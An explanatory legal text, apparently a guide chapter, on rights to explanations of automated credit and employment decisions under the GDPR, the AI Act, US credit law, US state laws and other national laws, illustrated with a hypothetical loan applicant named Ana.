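Three articles of the GDPR require an organisation to tell people about solely automated decisions. They use the same wording but apply at different times.

| Article | When it applies | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | When the organisation collects data from the person | As she fills in the application form |
| 14 | After it obtains data from someone else, within a month at most | If the lender looks up her debts in a credit register |
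| 15 | When the person asks, normally within a month | After the refusal, if she requests it |

In each case the organisation must disclose that it makes automated decisions and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences for the person. The articles require this "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22, so an organisation may not have to describe the logic when an officer actually makes the decision. Article 12 also requires the information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

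On the application form, the lender can tell Ana that it calculates a score from her income, years in job and debt ratio, and that it refuses people with low scores. It can't yet tell her that a third year in her job would have raised her score to 330. It can tell her that after the refusal, but she may have to ask, because the GDPR does not require a lender to include reasons in the refusal.

The articles never use the word "explanation". Article 22 lists rights to human intervention, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision. Recital 71 repeats this list and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are not binding, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether this one gave Ana any right to an explanation.

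### The dispute over a right to explanation

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of why it reached a particular decision. They argued that the GDPR required only the general explanation, and they preferred to call this a right to be informed.

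The European Parliament had wanted to put a right to an explanation into the binding articles, but the final version mentions it only in the recital. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi inferred that the legislators had left it out of the articles on purpose. They also argued that Articles 13 and 14 can only concern the system in general, because those articles normally apply before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 repeats the same wording, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", so they thought it should have the same meaning. They accepted that courts might later derive a right to explanation from the GDPR's other safeguards.

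In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the recipient can use it. It should at least enable people to exercise their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. On this reading, Articles 13 to 15 already contain a right to explanation, even if they don't call it that.

Selbst and Powles also doubted that explaining the system is separate from explaining the decision. If Ana has the loan formula and the values the lender entered for her, she can calculate her 270 points and find the penalty herself. This works for the loan model but not for a large network.

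Their argument from the purpose of the information is stronger, because people can't easily contest a decision without knowing its basis. The drafting history favours Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, but the legislators kept the words "meaningful information about the logic involved". Someone still had to decide what those words meant for a person whose application had already been rejected.

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, thought that a right to explanation would probably not help people much even if it existed. It would cover only significant decisions that were fully automated, and the explanations machine learning researchers could supply might not be the kind lawyers had in mind. More broadly, they objected that individuals have to enforce such rights themselves, and most lack the time and knowledge to do so. They placed more hope in duties on organisations,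 such as assessing a system's effects before using it, although they considered explanations built around one person's case more promising than explanations of a whole model.

Some evidence supports their objection. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know about their right to human intervention in automated decisions. Individual explanations can also fail to reveal harm to a group. In the earlier example, a lender secretly refused everyone from one district. Unless the lender admitted using the address, a resident could not have learned from the explanation of her own refusal that all her neighbours had been refused too.

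### What the Court of Justice settled

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the central question in 2025, in case C-203/22. Its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10 contract because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR by not providing meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not adequately explaining why it could not. That ruling was final, but the court that had to enforce it did not know what to order the agency to do, so it asked the Court of Justice.

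The Court answered that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data it used and how. The Court called this a genuine right to an explanation and based it on Article 15, partly because people need an explanation to challenge a decision under Article 22. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi correctly argued that a recital could not create such a right, but the Court did not accept their reading of Article 15. Its reasoning is much closer to that of Selbst and Powles.

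According to the Court, handing over the algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because none of these is concise or intelligible. This is obvious for a large network, since hardly anyone could use its raw weights.

The loan formula is a harder case because it fits on one line, and Ana might be able to use it. But she could not see from the formula alone what the lender had entered for her, so she could not spot a mistake such as a wrong starting date for her job. She also needs the values, which she should get because the Court requires that people learn which data the organisation used.

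The words "actually applied" also legally require post hoc explanations to be faithful to the model. The lender that hid its refusal of a whole district behind a rule about debt would break the law by sending applicants that rule, because it was not the procedure the lender applied. It is less clear what a lender should do if it has nothing to hide but uses a complex model. Shapley values may reasonably summarize how the model reached a score, but they depend on the choice of reference applicant, and the Court gave no test for how closely a summary must match the model.

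The Court did say that it could be appropriate to explain a decision by telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, in the same year that Wachter and Mittelstadt denied that a right to explanation existed. All three wanted organisations to offer counterfactuals whether or not the law required them.

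A single counterfactual may still not satisfy the duty. If the lender told Ana only that she would have got the loan with an income of 45,000 euros, she would not learn that it had also used her debts and her time in the job. Her three counterfactuals together would reveal all three factors.

#### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally excluded access to information that would compromise a company's trade secrets. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's protected data, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

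An agency can therefore no longer decide by itself to give an applicant only a general outline and withhold the weights, as SCHUFA did. The Court did not say that the applicant always wins, however. Some companies have a real secret to protect, and even counterfactuals can leak it. If Ana knew that she scored 270 and that another 15,000 euros of income would bring her to 330, she could work out that each thousand euros of income adds four points. A competitor that collected enough such letters could reconstruct the whole formula.

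National courts and authorities have been applying Article 22 to credit scores. PPC Land reports that the Austrian authority ruled some automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and that two months later a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it calculates individual scores. The Dutch authority has published draft guidance on what such explanations should contain.

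### The fine on Uber

The GDPR restricts automation and separately requires information, so an organisation can break both rules at once. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking both. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* ranks the fine as the second-largest under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion fine. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

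The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision, which concerns events between 2018 and 2022. The finding on automation falls under Article 22 of the GDPR. Software temporarily deactivated a driver's account when Uber's systems flagged the driver for suspected fraud or when customers rated the driver too low, and it deactivated the account permanently if the low ratings persisted. PPC Land notes that the GDPR does not prohibit Uber from scoring or deactivating drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French authority CNIL, attributes the breach to the complete absence of human intervention, and explains that the decisions were significant because drivers without an account could not earn money through Uber.

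The authority concluded that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions, which breached Article 13. Article 13 applies when a company collects people's data, so it concerns general notices more than the reasons for a particular deactivation. Better notices would have corrected this breach without making the automated deactivations lawful.

According to PPC Land, the published summary does not divide the €825 million fine between the two findings, so the full amount can't be attributed to the poor explanation alone. The same group of drivers had already prompted a €10 million fine in December 2023, which CNIL describes as a penalty for failing to inform them. That fine was much smaller, which suggests that automation accounts for most of the new one, but the comparison is rough because the two cases covered different failures.

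Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment. The company denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts one of the authority's central findings of fact. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that the fine is disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That number is more relevant to the size of the fine than to whether Uber broke the law, since Article 22 protects each person separately. The length of the suspensions could matter more to whether Uber broke the law, because a court might not consider a very short loss of income significant.

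The drivers' complaint is also relevant to Edwards and Veale's doubts. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, submitted it for them in 2020, and the fine came six years later. Few drivers could have pursued such a case alone. But the European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations, which also benefits drivers who never complained.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

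In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. PPC Land describes the new version as replacing an individual right with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would explicitly allow an organisation to leave a decision to software even if a human could have taken it.

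The change matters most for the contract exception. At present, a lender with ten applications a day would find it hard to call automation necessary, because an employee could easily read them. Under the Commission's version, the availability of that employee would no longer count against the lender. (The UK, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already relaxed its own version of Article 22.)

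PPC Land suggests that the Commission's text would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. That is plausible for the finding on automation, although Uber would still have had to show that deactivating drivers this way was necessary for its contracts with them. Rewriting Article 22 would not by itself have excused the poor information Uber provided under Article 13.

The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text. The governments seem unenthusiastic about the Commission's plan to allow some fully automated decisions. The Council's first draft, which Cyprus prepared when it chaired the meetings in early 2026, deleted the plan and kept the existing prohibition, according to a German news report, *Datenschutz-Reform*.

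The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* both list the main changes the Council wants to make to the GDPR. Neither list includes Article 22, as we would expect if the governments had kept the deletion. But short summaries leave things out, so the Council's own text is a more reliable source for an organisation planning to rely on this point.

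Lewis Silkin reports that the Council's position would also give organisations lighter information duties in low-risk situations. They could treat requests for access as excessive if they can show an abusive intention, for example when someone sends many nearly identical requests solely to cause harm. A single request from Ana about her refusal would not qualify.

Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council agreed its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The article, relying on the privacy group noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while centre-left members have defended the existing ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Negotiations between the two institutions can begin only once Parliament adopts a position, and the present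 Article 22 remains law until they reach an agreement.

### The separate right in the AI Act

Under the GDPR, a lender can avoid the duty to explain an automated decision by having an officer make the decision, provided the officer's involvement is meaningful. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, even if a person made the final decision.

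| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Any automated processing of personal data | A high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure |
| Human involvement | No meaningful involvement | A person may decide on the basis of the system's output |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
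| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which may be a credit agency | The organisation using the system, such as the lender |
| What to explain | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

If a loan officer had refused Ana after looking at her score, Article 86 would entitle her to know what part the score played in the decision and what else counted. The answer would include the officer's own reasons, which no method for explaining models can supply.

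Annex III includes creditworthiness assessment, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. But the model also has to be an AI system, and the Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Ana would probably have no rights under Article 86 if the lender's staff wrote the loan formula by hand, but she might if a learning algorithm produced the same formula. The GDPR does not distinguish between handwritten and learned formulas.

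Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. For many loans, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 does. It lets consumers ask for an explanation and a human review of a credit assessment that involves automated processing, even if that processing is not the sole basis of the decision. Member states were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. A borrower like Ana might therefore never need Article 86. It would be more useful to a job applicant rejected with the help of a high-risk system.

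#### Whether Article 86 already applies

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its main rules on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. For the systems in Annex III, those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Apart from such exceptions, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as originally planned.

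Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the delay, it has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 86 may not be of much use yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. The deployer's duty to tell people that it used such a system in a decision about them has also been postponed, so a refused applicant might not know to ask for an explanation. The provider's duty to give deployers the information they need to interpret the system's output has been postponed too, so a lender that bought its model could receive a request for an explanation before it had any right under the Act to the information it would need to answer.

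A transitional rule is another obstacle. According to Legal 500, the Act covers a high-risk system already in service when the rules start to apply only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this leaves out every private lender's existing credit model for now. A model that never changes significantly could stay outside the Act even after December 2027.

The transitional rule makes it hard to rely on Article 86 today, although a refused applicant could reasonably argue that Annex III already lists credit assessment and that the legislators would have named the article if they had meant to postpone it. Until a court decides the question, the applicant has a safer claim under the GDPR if software made the decision, or under the national law implementing the Consumer Credit Directive if an officer did.

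## Finding out what the law requires in the United States and elsewhere

An American lender that refused Ana would owe her reasons, whether software or an officer made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Congress amended it in 1976 to give refused applicants a right to reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now maintains the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

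### The adverse action notice

The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If she has to ask, she has 60 days to do so, and the lender has 30 days to answer. BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action* quotes the regulation's rule that it isn't enough to cite internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score. So the lender couldn't just tell Ana that she had scored 270 and needed 330.

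The official commentary on this part of the regulation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender must state a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

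The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A notice that gave Ana's reasons as "length of employment" and "debt ratio" could therefore be complete. She would know where to look for a mistake in her records, but not that one more year in her job would have got her the loan.

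Many lenders combine a score with an officer's judgement, and the reasons they give must come from whichever part the applicant failed. Suppose the lender refused everyone below 300 automatically and sent scores from 300 to 329 to an officer. Ana's reasons would come only from the scored factors. If the officer refused someone with 310 points, the reasons would have to come from both the score and the officer's review. If an applicant passed scoring with 340 points but an officer refused him over his employment history, the lender would have to give the officer's reasons, even if the model had also scored his time in the job.

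### Picking reasons from a score

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the principal reasons from a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of a reference group:

$$d_i = \bar{s}_i - s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the applicant's points for factor *i*, and $\bar{s}_i$ is the group's average for the same factor. The lender reports the factors with the largest shortfalls $d_i$. The group is applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark in the first method, and all applicants in the second. For example, if applicants who just passed averaged four years in their jobs, they averaged 40 points for that factor. Ana received 20, so her shortfall is 20 points before any share of the penalty.

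The two groups may have different averages, so the choice between them can change the reasons. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either official method, but it doesn't define how similar they must be. A lender using Shapley values, as Nair and colleagues propose, could check the similarity by running its method and an official one on the same refused applicants and counting how often the reasons match.

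The official methods suit a scoring system in which each factor earns its own points. They are harder to apply to the loan model's 50-point penalty because the commentary gives no rule for dividing points between two factors. The commentary does require lenders to specifically disclose any factor that causes an automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy. The penalty isn't such a factor, since an applicant with a high enough income can still be approved despite it.

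### Information from a credit agency

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender has used information from a credit agency. According to regalert.today, the lender's notice must include the agency's name and contact details, a statement that the agency did not make the decision and can't explain it, and a statement of the applicant's right to a free copy of the report. The applicant can dispute errors in the report with the agency.

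If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries about the applicant is one of them. These factors explain the score, which may be only part of the lender's decision, so under the CFPB's commentary, they can't replace the principal reasons. Telling Ana that the lender had consulted a credit report wouldn't be enough either. If the lender refused her because the report showed unpaid debts, the notice would have to give the unpaid debts as the reason.

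The two notices are most useful together. Suppose the report lists a loan that Ana has already paid off, which raises her recorded debt ratio from 35% to 40%. From the lender's reasons she knows to check her debts, and in the free report she can find the entry to dispute. With the correct figure she would score 335.

### Black boxes and the withdrawn circulars

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued circulars explaining how it thought the duty applied to complex models. They were guidance to the agencies that enforce the law and created no new duties. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. CDIA, which represents credit-reporting companies, quotes the bureau's position that lenders must give specific reasons even when a black-box model makes those reasons difficult to identify. Under that position, a lender that couldn't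 find out why its model had refused someone still had to give the reasons.

The bureau issued the second circular, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), in September 2023 and published it officially the following April. It concerned the checklist of common reasons in the sample forms attached to Regulation B. As Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports, the circular said that lenders using complex models could not rely on the checklist when it didn't accurately or specifically give their reasons. If a model had marked Ana down because of where she shopped, ticking the nearest box on the form would not have been enough. The bureau was particularly concerned about data from outside the application or credit file, because applicants may not expect a lender to use it.

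CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's explanation that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

The bureau withdrew its statement about black boxes, but the rules it was based on still apply. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B and the commentary require specific and accurate reasons, with no exception for models that are hard to explain. A lender would be unwise to treat the withdrawal as permission to send vague notices, especially since applicants can sue under the act themselves. The bureau may now be less likely to pursue such lenders, which would leave more of the enforcement to applicants.

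### What Colorado adds

States are adding their own duties, several of which cover employment and housing as well as credit. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the new law drops the requirements to assess a system's risks and impacts and to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Edwards and Veale had placed more hope in duties like these, which fall on organisations, than in individual rights. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), relies mainly on telling people about a decision and letting them challenge it.

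The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that materially influences a decision about credit, employment, housing, education, insurance, health care or essential government services. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary, defines the technology broadly enough to include any computed score that helps someone make a decision about a person. The law therefore still applies when an officer is involved in the decision, whereas an officer's involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The law also seems to apply whether the lender's staff wrote the loan formula or an algorithm learned it. Very simple tools may be exempt. The version the General Assembly first considered excluded calculators, as well as spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning.

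A Colorado applicant in Ana's position would receive information at three points:

1. Before the lender uses the model, it must tell her that it does so and how she can learn more. A prominent public notice or a link near the application form is enough.
2. Within 30 days after refusing her, it must describe the decision and the model's role in plain language. It must also explain her rights and give her a simple way to ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data used.
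3. If she asks, it must tell her how to obtain and correct her data, and offer human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

She can have false facts corrected, but the law does not require the lender to correct a score or a prediction. If the lender had recorded the wrong starting date for her job, she could have the date corrected and then ask the lender to reconsider. If all her data were right and she only thought the 50-point penalty was unfair, she would have to persuade the human reviewer.

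Under the bill as introduced, this reviewer needed the authority to change the decision, had to look at the primary evidence and could not default to the system's output. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a company that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable has to support that claim with specific evidence. Relevant factors include the potential harm to the person, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified staff.

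The statute requires a description of the model's role, not the reasons for the result. "We used a credit score, and applicants below 330 are refused" describes the role accurately but doesn't tell Ana what lowered her score. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions* (2026) reports that the attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 would also have required the principal reasons. The attorney general's office revised the draft in October and adopted final rules on 19 November. The National Law Review's short summary of the final rules doesn't mention principal reasons, but companies should check the final rules before assuming that the requirement was dropped. The requirement matters most for rejected job applicants, because federal law already gives refused borrowers a right to reasons but gives job applicants no such general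 right.

Lenders can combine the Colorado disclosure with the federal notice if the result satisfies both laws. An ordinary federal notice wouldn't satisfy Colorado's, because it doesn't have to describe the model's role or mention human review. A lender can add a brief statement that it used the technology, with instructions for getting more information and exercising the Colorado rights. Both laws allow 30 days, but the federal period starts when the application is complete and Colorado's starts at the decision, so a notice that meets the federal deadline will normally meet Colorado's too.

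A company may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it has withheld something. In the European Union, by contrast, an authority or court decides what the person may see.

### Who can enforce the Colorado law, and when

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties and consumer rights, and the law gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation before taking action, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise is not binding and does not define the phrase. The Chamber wanted any duties to apply no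 sooner than twelve months after the final rules were published.

A lawsuit may delay enforcement further. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 act in April 2026, and on 27 April a federal magistrate judge approved a pause that xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly requested. Under the order, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction after final adoption of the rules for the 2024 act "or any legislation that may replace or amend" it (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026). If the period runs from 19 November, it ends on 17 December 2026.

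According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general can't enforce the replacement law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) adds that violations through the fourteenth day can't be penalized or investigated. If the court refused the injunction on 1 March 2027, a lender that had sent no Colorado disclosures in January would face no penalty for that, but it could be investigated and penalized for violations from 16 March.

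Moore & Van Allen point out that xAI may not file a request. There would then be no ruling to count the 14 days from, and the parties might have to ask the court when enforcement can begin. The order limits the attorney general's power to punish violations, but it doesn't change the law's effective date or the federal duty to give reasons.

### California, Connecticut and Minnesota

In 2025, California approved the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply only to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which the National Law Review explains as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. A score that an officer properly weighs against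 other evidence would be covered in Colorado but not in California.

Where the California rules apply, the business must give people a notice before it uses the technology. The notice explains the purpose, how the technology works, which categories of personal information affect its output, and what happens if the person opts out. The person can then opt out, although a business doesn't have to allow this if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. After the decision, the person can ask how the system processed their information and how the business used the result. The business normally has 45 days to answer and may withhold trade secrets.

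These rules cover lending decisions, but they are less likely to help Ana than a tenant or job applicant. California's privacy law exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already regulates, which includes most of what people tell a lender in a loan application.

Connecticut's 2026 CART Act began to impose duties on 1 October 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). One requires large employers to disclose, in the notices they must send before mass layoffs, whether the layoffs involved AI. This disclosure covers the layoffs as a whole and doesn't explain why the employer chose a particular worker or how that worker could contest the choice.

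A separate amendment to Connecticut's privacy law, in effect since July 2026, is closer to a right to an explanation. Where feasible, it lets people question the result of profiling behind a significant automated decision and learn the reason for it. Minnesota's privacy law, in effect since July 2025, also requires the organisation, if feasible, to tell people what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do to get one in the future. This comes close to requiring the counterfactuals that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed, although theirs did not always show what a person could do in the future. For example, telling Ana that she would have been approved with a different past wouldn't tell her what to do next. Many lenders fall outside the Minnesota law, however, for the same reason as in California.

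### The United Kingdom's looser version of Article 22

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to automate a significant decision that does not use sensitive data, so a lender can let software decide loan applications even if it receives only ten a day. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

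In exchange, the organisation must give people information about the significant automated decisions it has taken about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People can still request meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice's 2025 judgment on the right to an explanation doesn't bind UK courts, although they may take it into account.

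In 2020 the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, the most detailed official advice on what an explanation should contain. It describes six types of explanation, which cover the reasons for an individual decision, the data used to make it, who is responsible, what the organisation has done to make the system fair, what it has done to make it safe and accurate, and how the system affects people and society.

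This guidance isn't law, and it lets organisations choose the types of explanation that suit the situation. For Ana, the reasons and the data would matter most. The regulator marked the guidance as under review after the 2025 Act, so a lender should check for a newer version before relying on what this one says about legal duties.

### Australia's duty to publish

From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests and a computer program uses personal information to make it, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. The duty can therefore cover a program that produces a score for a loan officer to use in deciding on loans.

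The policy must state what kinds of personal information the programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or help to make. Ana could learn from it before applying that software uses applicants' income and debts to assess loans, and could decide to go elsewhere. She would learn nothing new from it after a refusal, because the policy is the same for everyone. She could use Australia's existing rights to see and correct her personal information, but the new duty wouldn't entitle her to the reasons for the lender's refusal.

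### China, Brazil and South Africa

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests. They may also refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The law doesn't say what the explanation must contain.

Brazil's general data protection law lets people request a review of a solely automated decision that affects their interests, including one about their credit profile. On request, the organisation must give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used, but it may withhold information to protect trade secrets. If it does, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. In 2019 Brazil removed the requirement that a human carry out the review, so a lender might satisfy a request by running Ana's application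 through software again. If her data were right and the model unchanged, she would get the same score of 270.

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act generally prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated profiling, and it mentions creditworthiness by name. A lender can automate a decision about a contract if it grants the applicant's request. If it refuses the request, it must let the applicant make representations and give her enough information about the underlying logic to do so. Even an accurate explanation would therefore fall short if it left Ana unable to argue her case.

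### The laws side by side

In the table, "significant" stands for each law's wording about legal or similarly serious effects. The last column lists the steps each law provides for; a person may have other remedies under other laws.

| Law | Trigger | What the person learns | When | What the person can then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusal of credit, by software or a person | Specific principal reasons | Within 30 days of a complete application, or on later request | Check the reasons; sue if the lender breaks the rules |
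| US: Fair Credit Reporting Act | Refusal based on a credit report or score | The agency's name; any score used and its key factors | With or after the refusal | Get a free report and dispute errors |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Technology materially influences an important decision | The decision, the technology's role and the person's rights | General notice before; details within 30 days after an adverse decision | Correct data; request human review |
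| California, from 1 January 2027 | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | How the system works; on request, how it was used on the person | Notice before use; answer normally within 45 days of a request | Opt out, or appeal to a human where the business offers that instead |
| Connecticut, CART Act | Mass layoffs that require notice | Whether the layoffs involved AI | In the layoff notice | No step tied to this disclosure |
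| EU: GDPR | Solely automated significant decision | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | General information at collection; the rest normally within a month of a request | Obtain human intervention, give a view and contest |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; on request, the logic involved | No fixed time for the first; normally a month for the second | Make representations, obtain human intervention and contest |
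| Australia, from 10 December 2026 | Program makes or directly supports a significant decision | Kinds of data and decisions | In the privacy policy at all times | No step tied to this disclosure |
| China | Automated decision with a major effect | An explanation, with no set content | On request | Refuse a solely automated decision |
| Brazil | Solely automated decision affecting the person's interests | Criteria and procedures | On request | Request a review, not necessarily by a human |
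| South Africa | Refusal based solely on automated profiling | Enough of the underlying logic to respond | No fixed time | Make representations |

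## Writing an explanation of a decision that meets the legal duty

Most of these laws take only a phrase or two to describe the explanation a lender must give Ana, and they leave the writing to the lender. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, went into much more detail in April 2026, when it published a 31-page draft on how to explain decisions that fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

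The draft is not law. The regulator invited comments on it until 26 May. In the notice for CPDP's May workshop, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the regulator said it would publish the guidance "later this year". No final version seems to have appeared by the autumn, so a lender should check for one before relying on the draft's details.

### From the choice of model to the wording

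A lender should check whether it can explain a model before using it. PPC Land (2026) describes how the regulator sorts models on a scale from readable to opaque.

| Position on the scale | Examples | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A few rules, a small regression formula, a small decision tree | Describe the steps |
| Can be made transparent | Many rules, a formula with many variables, a large tree, some neural networks | Add techniques such as attributions or counterfactuals |
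| Opaque | Models whose outputs follow no steady pattern, often with many factors | Establish before use whether it can explain the decisions at all |

A readable model is linear, meaning that a change in an input has a proportionate effect. It is also monotone, meaning that the effect always has the same direction, and it has few interacting factors. The regulator's example is a formula that predicts house prices in Groningen as 100,000 euros plus 5,000 for each square metre. The loan model is monotone and has only three factors, but the 50-point penalty makes it non-linear. It would probably still count as readable, since the penalty takes only one sentence to state.

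Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) sets out two explanations that the organisation then owes people. The organisation gives everyone a general explanation without waiting for a request, usually before the decision. This covers all the categories of personal data that it may process and how heavily the factors count overall. When a person asks about their own decision, the organisation gives a specific explanation, which has to contain the data used as factors, their weight in that decision, the algorithm's steps, any intermediate results such as a score, and how the data relate to the outcome. For a complex case, the organisation can extend the usual one-month deadline by up to two months if it announces the delay within the first month.

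Ana's lender would therefore list the three factors, the penalty and the pass mark of 330 on its application form. After refusing her, it would also give her own value for each factor and show how these values produced 270 points.

The general explanation matters most when people would never guess what an organisation looks at. In October 2026 the Dutch regulator reported on a check of 29 debt-collection agencies. According to Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026), agencies use algorithms to search public registers and social media for information about debtors, then calculate the chance of recovering the money. The regulator wants the agencies to list the personal data they process and explain clearly to debtors how they use algorithms. Someone who doesn't know that an agency looked at their social media can hardly object that it found the wrong person's account.

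An explanation can contain everything required and still be unreadable. The regulator recommends two layers, a short overview followed by more detail for those who want it. According to Hogan Lovells, the overview should state what the decision was, that it was automated, what it means for the person, which rights the person has and which data mattered most. The second layer contains the personal explanation of how the algorithm reached its result.

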